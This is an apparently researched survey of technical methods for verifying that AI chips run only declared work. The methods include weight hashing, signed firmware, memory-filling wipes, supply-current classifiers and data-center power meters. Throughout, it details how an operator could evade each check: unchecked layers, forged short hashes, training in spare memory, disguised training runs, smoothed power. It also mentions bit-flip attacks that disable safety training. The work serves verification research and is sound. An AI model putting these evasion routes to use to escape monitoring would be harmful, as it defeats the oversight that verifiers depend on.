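Hashing memory takes longer than reading it because the chip also has to do arithmetic on every byte. Gan and Ghodsi tested an 8.6-gigabyte language model, GPT2-XL. A server processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card was up to 269 times as fast. If both figures refer to the same hash function, the card took about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 gigabytes per second, which is 12 percent of the rate at which it can read its memory. At this speed, hashing an H200's entire memory would take 1.6 seconds, more than 50 times the theoretical minimum.

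Hashing for 1.6 seconds an hour takes up 0.04 percent of one chip's time, but the firmware needs access to the chip's main processors to run the hash that fast. At the server processor's speed, the same hash would take about seven minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise puts a conventional check of a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes.

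Gan and Ghodsi also saved memory by hashing the scattered weights in place, which took only 54 megabytes. Copying them into one continuous block first took another 8.6 gigabytes. That method wouldn't work on an H200 with 80 gigabytes of weights, because there isn't room for a second copy.

Freezing a chip wastes more computing time when other chips have to wait for it, as Shavit recognized. If 2,048 chips were training together and each froze for 1.6 seconds about once an hour, at least one of them would be frozen about 60 percent of the time. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, that falls to 0.4 percent. Hourly hashes are therefore practical mainly for serving, where fewer chips usually have to wait for one another. A group of eight would lose about 0.4 percent of its time, or an eighth of that if all eight froze at once.

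### Checks designed to catch flipped bits

Security researchers have already tested ways to check weights while a model is running. They were worried about attackers who flip a few bits in memory to ruin a model's accuracy or disable its safety training. One way to flip bits is Rowhammer, which reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows change.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) tested hashes on six image-recognition networks. The researchers calculated which layers an attacker would most likely target and stored an 8-bit hash for each. While the network ran, their program recomputed the hashes and compared them with the stored ones. Checking one to five layers was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms. On a small ARM processor, the checks added at most 0.03 percent to the running time.

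These results don't carry over to a verifier whose opponent is the operator. An operator could train only the layers that the program doesn't check. An 8-bit hash also has only 256 possible values, so an operator who knew how the program calculated it could adjust a weight until the hash matched again. HASHTAG reads the weights in a secret order, but that order would be hard to keep secret on a machine the operator controls. A verifier would need a longer hash that covers every layer, which takes more computation.

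*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model without hashing its weights. It gives the model a fixed test input of about 200 tokens, has it produce one token, and compares the output of a late layer with a stored reference. Any difference means something in the calculation has changed. On an NVIDIA A100, this detected more than 94 percent of single flipped bits and nearly all cases with several flips. Running the test after every prompt added about 1 to 7.7 percent to the computing time.

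Training changes far more than one bit, so a test like this would almost certainly detect it. The verifier doesn't need to know where the weights are, but would have to keep the test inputs secret until the check and know exactly which hardware and software should produce the reference output. However, a correct answer proves only that the operator has access to an unchanged copy of the model. The operator could send the tests to that copy and train another one.

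### Trusting the firmware

A hash can't be trusted if the operator can replace the firmware that computes it, because the new firmware could always report the approved hash. Shavit proposes that chips run only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and that the manufacturer sign only versions that take snapshots. The chips would also have to reject older versions and report when they installed the new one, so that an operator couldn't wait until just before an inspection to update. NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

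This works less well against a state, which might pressure a manufacturer into adding a secret way to turn the snapshots off. A state also has unlimited physical access to its own chips, which is generally enough to defeat their built-in protections. Shavit relies on inspections to catch physical attacks, because most leave damage that is hard to hide. Inspectors would check each sampled chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.

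Separate hardware could do the job instead. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimate that one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips.

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie instead proposes putting a small open-source chip underneath the HBM, where it could observe memory traffic directly and take snapshots. It could work with AI chips from several manufacturers because they all use the same HBM standard, and its position would make it difficult to tamper with. Unlike a retrofit, it would have to be installed when the manufacturer assembles the AI chip and its memory.

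### What an unchanged hash leaves out

The main weakness of this approach, even with perfectly trustworthy firmware, is that an unchanged hash gives no information about the rest of memory. An operator who runs the training elsewhere doesn't need to swap weights before a check.

Take an H200 that holds 80 gigabytes of declared weights. The other 61 gigabytes are available for the KV cache, activations and anything the operator wants to hide. Ordinary training with Adam needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, two for the gradient, four for the master copy and eight for the running averages. The spare memory therefore has room for

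$$\frac{61 \times 10^9}{16} \approx 3.8 \text{ billion weights}$$

before counting activations. Many chips can share one model, so this is not a limit on the model's size. Each of V3's chips needed about 23 gigabytes for its working weights, optimizer state and gradient totals. By this estimate, 2,048 H200s could hold all of that beside 80 gigabytes of untouched weights, with 38 gigabytes per chip left for activations.

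The hidden training would reduce the operator's service to users, since it would take up computing time and space needed for the KV cache. A verifier who knew how many tokens the chips should produce might notice the shortfall. But chips with few users have plenty of spare memory and computing time, and the operator could keep the declared weights in memory just to pass the check, without ever using them. The design by Qi and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it checks weights as the chip reads them.

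LoRA needs even less memory because it can use the declared model as its frozen part instead of loading a second copy. The 207-million-weight adapter from the earlier example would take about 3.3 gigabytes, including its optimizer state, and the hash of the main model would never change.

The verifier could also try hashing the KV cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a defense against flipped bits in which the server hashes each completed block of a shared cache and checks the hash whenever another request uses the block. Completed blocks shouldn't change, so a similar check could expose gradient totals or optimizer state that a chip keeps rewriting in place. The operator could evade the check by writing each new version to a fresh block and discarding the old one. The verifier would have to recompute a block from the prompt and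 the approved weights to confirm that it holds cache data.

### Accounting for all of memory

Other proposals are meant to leave no spare memory. Cankaya's system has an optional addition called memory pinging, in which the verifier would request the contents of random memory locations and time the replies. This can confirm that declared weights are present. If the verifier first fills the unused memory with random data, it can also confirm that the operator hasn't put anything else there.

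Few questions are needed. If the operator discards 10 percent of the filler to make room for training, each random question has a 10 percent chance of hitting missing data, so 44 questions would reveal the gap with 99 percent probability. Finding the 3.3 gigabytes used by the LoRA adapter would take about 83 questions.

Timing matters because the operator could move the filler elsewhere and fetch it when asked. Data can cross a fast data-center network in microseconds, so a one-millisecond limit wouldn't show whether the answer came from the right chip. The verifier would have to fill all the memory within reach at the same time, including ordinary memory and disks.

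Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tested a way of doing this on H200s. To avoid sending huge amounts of random data over the network, the machine generates its own filler from a short random key. Each piece of filler is a hash that depends on earlier pieces:

$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big)$$

Here $L(n)$ is the filler for location $n$, $H$ is a hash function, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are earlier locations. An operator who threw away some of the filler would have to recompute a long chain of hashes to get it back, and couldn't finish before the time limit.

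Filling the memory takes a lot of computation because many of the hashes are too easy to recompute and can serve only as intermediate steps. Filling 130 GiB in one piece would take 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 61 hours on the test server's main processor. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made this much faster. Amodo Design estimates from the test results that filling one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. With 15 terabytes of disks included, it could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed down sharply after the first 12 GiB.

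A server can't use its spare memory for a KV cache while that memory is full of filler, so this kind of wipe would have to interrupt service. If wipes took 43 minutes a day, the tray would lose 3 percent of its time. The operator would then reload the approved weights and start again with empty caches. Training could still happen between wipes, but the operator would have to save its results somewhere the wipe doesn't reach. Amodo Design expects that less than 1 GiB per system could remain unwiped. At 16 bytes per weight, that could hold the training state of up to 67 million weights, which is enough for a small adapter but far too few for a frontier model.

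Fingerprinting the weights in memory may be unnecessary if the verifier checks everything that leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of a cluster's inputs and outputs, so that the verifier can recompute a sample of the outputs with the approved model. A secretly trained model would be of little use if neither its answers nor its weights could leave the cluster.

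The objection is right if the checks on outputs are complete, but they probably won't be. A verifier who recomputes only a sample will miss some false outputs, and the operator might leak data through radio signals or the power lines. Small leaks are more useful to an operator who can train undisturbed for months and then send out only the finished result. Even at 10 megabytes per second, which would be a very large leak, sending a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours. If the verifier wiped the machines every day, the operator would lose the weights before sending one full copy. Without wipes, the operator could take as long as necessary or carry the weights out on a disk.

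## Detecting the optimizer step from a chip's supply current

Most of the checks described so far rely on sources such as the chip's firmware or the operator's account of where the weights are. A probe clamped around the chip's power cable avoids this. A chip draws current differently while it updates weights than while it computes gradients, and researchers have used this difference to recognize training on a real GPU. The probe can't count writes or read the weights, but these experiments are the closest anyone has come to a field test of weight writes as a sign of training.

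### Why the update is quiet

The optimizer step moves a lot of data and does very little arithmetic on it. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the H200 at 989 trillion operations and 4.8 terabytes of memory traffic per second, so a program has to do about 200 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy. The matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes can reach this ratio because the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens. The Adam update does about a dozen operations per weight while moving 30 bytes, which is less than half an operation per byte. The arithmetic circuits therefore spend nearly all of the update waiting for memory, and they draw less power than when they are multiplying.

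Serving shows the same effect. Wang and colleagues recorded GPU power in 405 serving runs and found that decode, which also spends much of its time waiting for memory, draws less power than prefill.

For a model with 8 billion weights on one H200, the Adam update's memory traffic takes at least 50 milliseconds. Depending on the software, it can take much longer. *NOVAK* (2026), which introduces a new optimizer, explains that combining the steps of the update into a single program cuts memory accesses from 20 per weight to 7.

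The probes in these experiments respond only to changes in current faster than about 34 cycles per second, so they don't measure the chip's average power. The "dip" during an update means that these fluctuations get weaker.

### Seventeen models on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of one H200, at about 10 million samples per second. For each of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, they recorded ten runs each of full fine-tuning, LoRA, training with gradient accumulation, and inference. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

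A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classifies each recording as training, inference or non-AI work. Its input is 30 numbers computed from the recording, most of which describe how the signal is spread over different frequencies. On models that were not used to fit it, the classifier was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for answering "training" every time.

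Such fast sampling was unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 samples per second, because nearly all of the signal lies below 20 kilohertz.

The inference recordings were of forward passes over whole batches of text, like prefill, with the same batch sizes as training. Prefill is the part of serving that is hardest to distinguish from training by the read-write ratio, so it is encouraging that the current distinguished these passes from training this well. But Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no decode, which takes up most of a typical chatbot server's time.

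They also tested four ways of disguising training. Disguised adapter training was the hardest to catch. A classifier trained only on the other disguises detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and adding a rule aimed at the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The rule finds the quietest 20 milliseconds of a recording and checks how far the signal falls below its usual level. It also requires most of the remaining signal to be at low frequencies, since an idle chip is quiet too but has a different spectrum. Without the rule, the same classifier caught the other three disguises at least 99 percent of the time.

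The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same number of tokens took 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could bear an extra 20 percent, and it might well bear 40 percent, so the high detection rates are more reassuring than the slowdown.

### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

A classifier like this needs examples of training, and an operator may use a disguise that the examples don't cover. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson instead tested whether a monitor could detect anything other than the chip's declared work. The study used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. Kimpson fitted the monitor to decode, prefill and idle recordings and gave it no examples of training.

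The monitor scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work. A new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that were recorded in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably from the previous one. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes. A classifier fitted to examples of training also detected all 188, so the monitor's advantage is that it didn't need the examples.

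The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes. It raised none during those 28 minutes of decode, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 230 an hour across the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

The monitor also depends on good recordings of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson fitted it to decode alone but used both decode and idle recordings to choose the threshold. Idle differed so much from decode that the threshold rose above the scores for training, and the monitor missed all 188 training episodes without raising any alarm to warn the verifier. Training during the reference recordings can have a similar effect, so inspectors would have to rule that out. They would also need recordings from several days.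 In a rough check, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days when its reference came from four minutes of one run.

Kimpson then refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The table shows the share of five-second windows that each version labeled as training.

| Work on the chip | Fitted without disguised training | Fitted with disguised training |
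|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Hardest hidden training run | 0% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

With disguised training added to its examples, the classifier detected the hidden run but misclassified all of the declared prefill as training. The refitted classifiers were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data, so differences in equipment and processing may explain part of this failure. The failure still suggests that 97 percent accuracy on one set of recordings may not hold for another operator's servers.

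### Updates that change nothing

Kimpson also recorded training that discarded every update, so the model never changed. The monitor flagged every window, as it did for training that kept its updates. An alarm therefore shows that the chip has done training-like computation, or at least something undeclared, but not that any weights have changed.

This monitor would flag almost anything undeclared. It was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during non-AI work, so the result leaves open whether another measurement of current could tell the two kinds of run apart. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue more generally in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that if two workloads produce the same power recording, any detector that uses only the recording has to treat them alike. A program can run the whole forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step and then discard its updates.

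Researchers tested three classifiers on simulated power recordings from a run that discarded its weight updates and from one that computed gradients without an optimizer step. Each classifier labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings as training. The simulation used the same power pattern for discarded updates as for ordinary training, so the classifiers could not have told them apart. The measurement on a real chip is therefore stronger evidence.

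Memory checks would give different results for these runs. A write counter would record two overwrites per step if the program writes the new weights and then restores the old ones, but none if it stores the new weights elsewhere and deletes them. A hash of the weights taken between steps would be unchanged in both cases.

The opposite error is also possible, because chips that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning or run evolution strategies get new weights without running a backward pass. Neither study that measured current recorded these workloads. If an operator replaced a model with a newly trained version of the same size, the current would probably look almost the same afterward.

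Under an agreement that permits only serving, mistaking discarded updates for training would matter little, because an operator with nothing to hide has little reason to compute updates and throw them away, and inspectors could ask about the exceptions. Missing the weight changes on chips that generate outputs is more serious, since these can be most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run.

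### When a step takes 20 seconds

The models in both studies were small enough to train on one GPU, and their updates came close together. For three models, Gargiulo and Kulp processed fewer micro-batches per update so that a complete cycle would fit into the five-second recording. Kimpson excluded windows containing only part of a step from the detection rates. These results provide little evidence about five-second windows that contain no update.

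A random five-second window would include an update only about a quarter of the time with V3's 20-second steps, and less than 5 percent of the time with the 105-second steps DeepSeek used for longer texts.

Continuous monitoring helps with this. Kimpson's windows start one second apart, so a short update falls within four or five of them in a row, which is enough to set off the alarm if the monitor flags each one. The monitor might also flag the windows between updates, because the backward pass is not part of any declared workload. No one seems to have tested either possibility on a run with such long steps.

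A shorter update is harder to deal with than a longer interval. Because of sharding, a V3 chip moves only about 13 gigabytes in an update, including its working copies, which takes 4 milliseconds at full memory speed. The dip rule averages the signal over 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal vanished for 4 of them, the average would fall by only 20 percent, but the rule requires a drop of at least 32 percent. A shorter averaging time might fix this, but would probably also pick up more brief pauses unrelated to training.

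V3's chips spent 0.29 seconds on the whole optimizer phase, probably mostly waiting for the network. A chip also draws less current while waiting, so the dip might last long enough to detect. But the dip would then mostly reflect network waits, which also occur at other points in training and when several chips serve one model.

With newer optimizers, the chip may also draw more current during the update. Muon's update multiplies matrices, so it uses the arithmetic circuits more than Adam's does. *MatrixFSDP* (2026) reports that a Muon update took 87 milliseconds of a 725-millisecond step for a model with 3.2 billion weights, sharded over eight A100 chips. That is long enough to detect easily, but the current might look more like that of the forward and backward passes. Many recent large models are trained with Muon, so the current during its update would be worth measuring.

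Both studies used the H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own power cable. Large training clusters mostly use modules that are mounted on a shared circuit board and have no separate cable to clamp. For these modules, a verifier would have to build sensors into the board or measure several chips together.

Rahman and Tajdari tested more hardware, covering nine types of GPU and machines with up to eight GPUs working together. They used readings that software collects from the chips once a second. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall and detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread across several GPUs, even when the disguise was new to it. Readings this infrequent can't resolve a 50-millisecond dip, so the classifier relies on longer patterns in power, memory and other measurements. It also requires hardware that stops the operator from forging the readings.

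In a side experiment, Rahman and Tajdari measured how many operations a chip performed per byte of memory traffic. This number did not reliably separate training from serving: in 101 of 286 setups that involved no training, it fell within the range for training. They concluded that a monitor has to follow how the chip's behavior changes over time. The read-write ratio is also a single number, so it may have the same problem.

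### Power at the data-center meter

A meter on a building's supply cable would avoid the need for a probe on every chip. It can't detect individual weight updates, but it may detect the chips in a large training run alternating in unison between computing and exchanging data. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by about 80 percent during these exchanges, and a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that such swings are already straining electrical equipment.

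Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could use this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated a data center's power draw. For the training part, they used a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which the chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. They then searched the power signal for the rhythm with a method that can follow it as it speeds up or slows down.

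In five-minute observations, the method detected at least 96 percent of the undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. The strongest disguise tested escaped detection in 13 percent of simulated day-long runs. In small training experiments, training with that disguise took 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

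This is more optimistic than *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which finds no distinguishing power signature in a 10-megawatt AI facility. That judgment is about what can be seen from outside, at the utility level, where many kinds of business could draw a load of that size. A faster meter on the facility's own supply gives the verifier more information, if real data centers behave like the simulation.

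This test would probably have missed V3's training, even with no attempt to hide it. The search covers rhythms with periods of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and V3's step took 20 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues expect that an operator who deliberately slowed the rhythm might lose efficiency, but V3's slow rhythm came from ordinary settings. The verifier could search for slower rhythms by observing for longer. If every part of the method scaled with the step time, a five-minute observation would become about 100 minutes, still short compared with a 54-day run.

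Serving may be harder to rule out than the simulation suggests. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that serving has no repeating pattern because requests start and finish at different times. Wang and colleagues found such a pattern on real GPUs when they kept a fixed number of requests running. The requests started together and finished at similar times, so prefill and decode alternated in regular cycles. The pattern would be less regular on busy servers with more varied requests, but bulk document processing might stay regular. In the simulation, inference with a repeating pattern triggered every classifier.

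The signal at the meter may also weaken for reasons unrelated to verification. To protect the electrical grid, NVIDIA has given its GB200 systems controls that limit how quickly power rises and keep it from falling too low. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* spreads an 80 percent drop in power at the rack over tens of seconds. An honest operator could install this equipment and hide the rhythm of training by accident. The verifier could place a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, or measure the current into and out of the equipment. If the smoothing happens inside the racks, the meters have to be there too, so the verifier again needs access to the machines.
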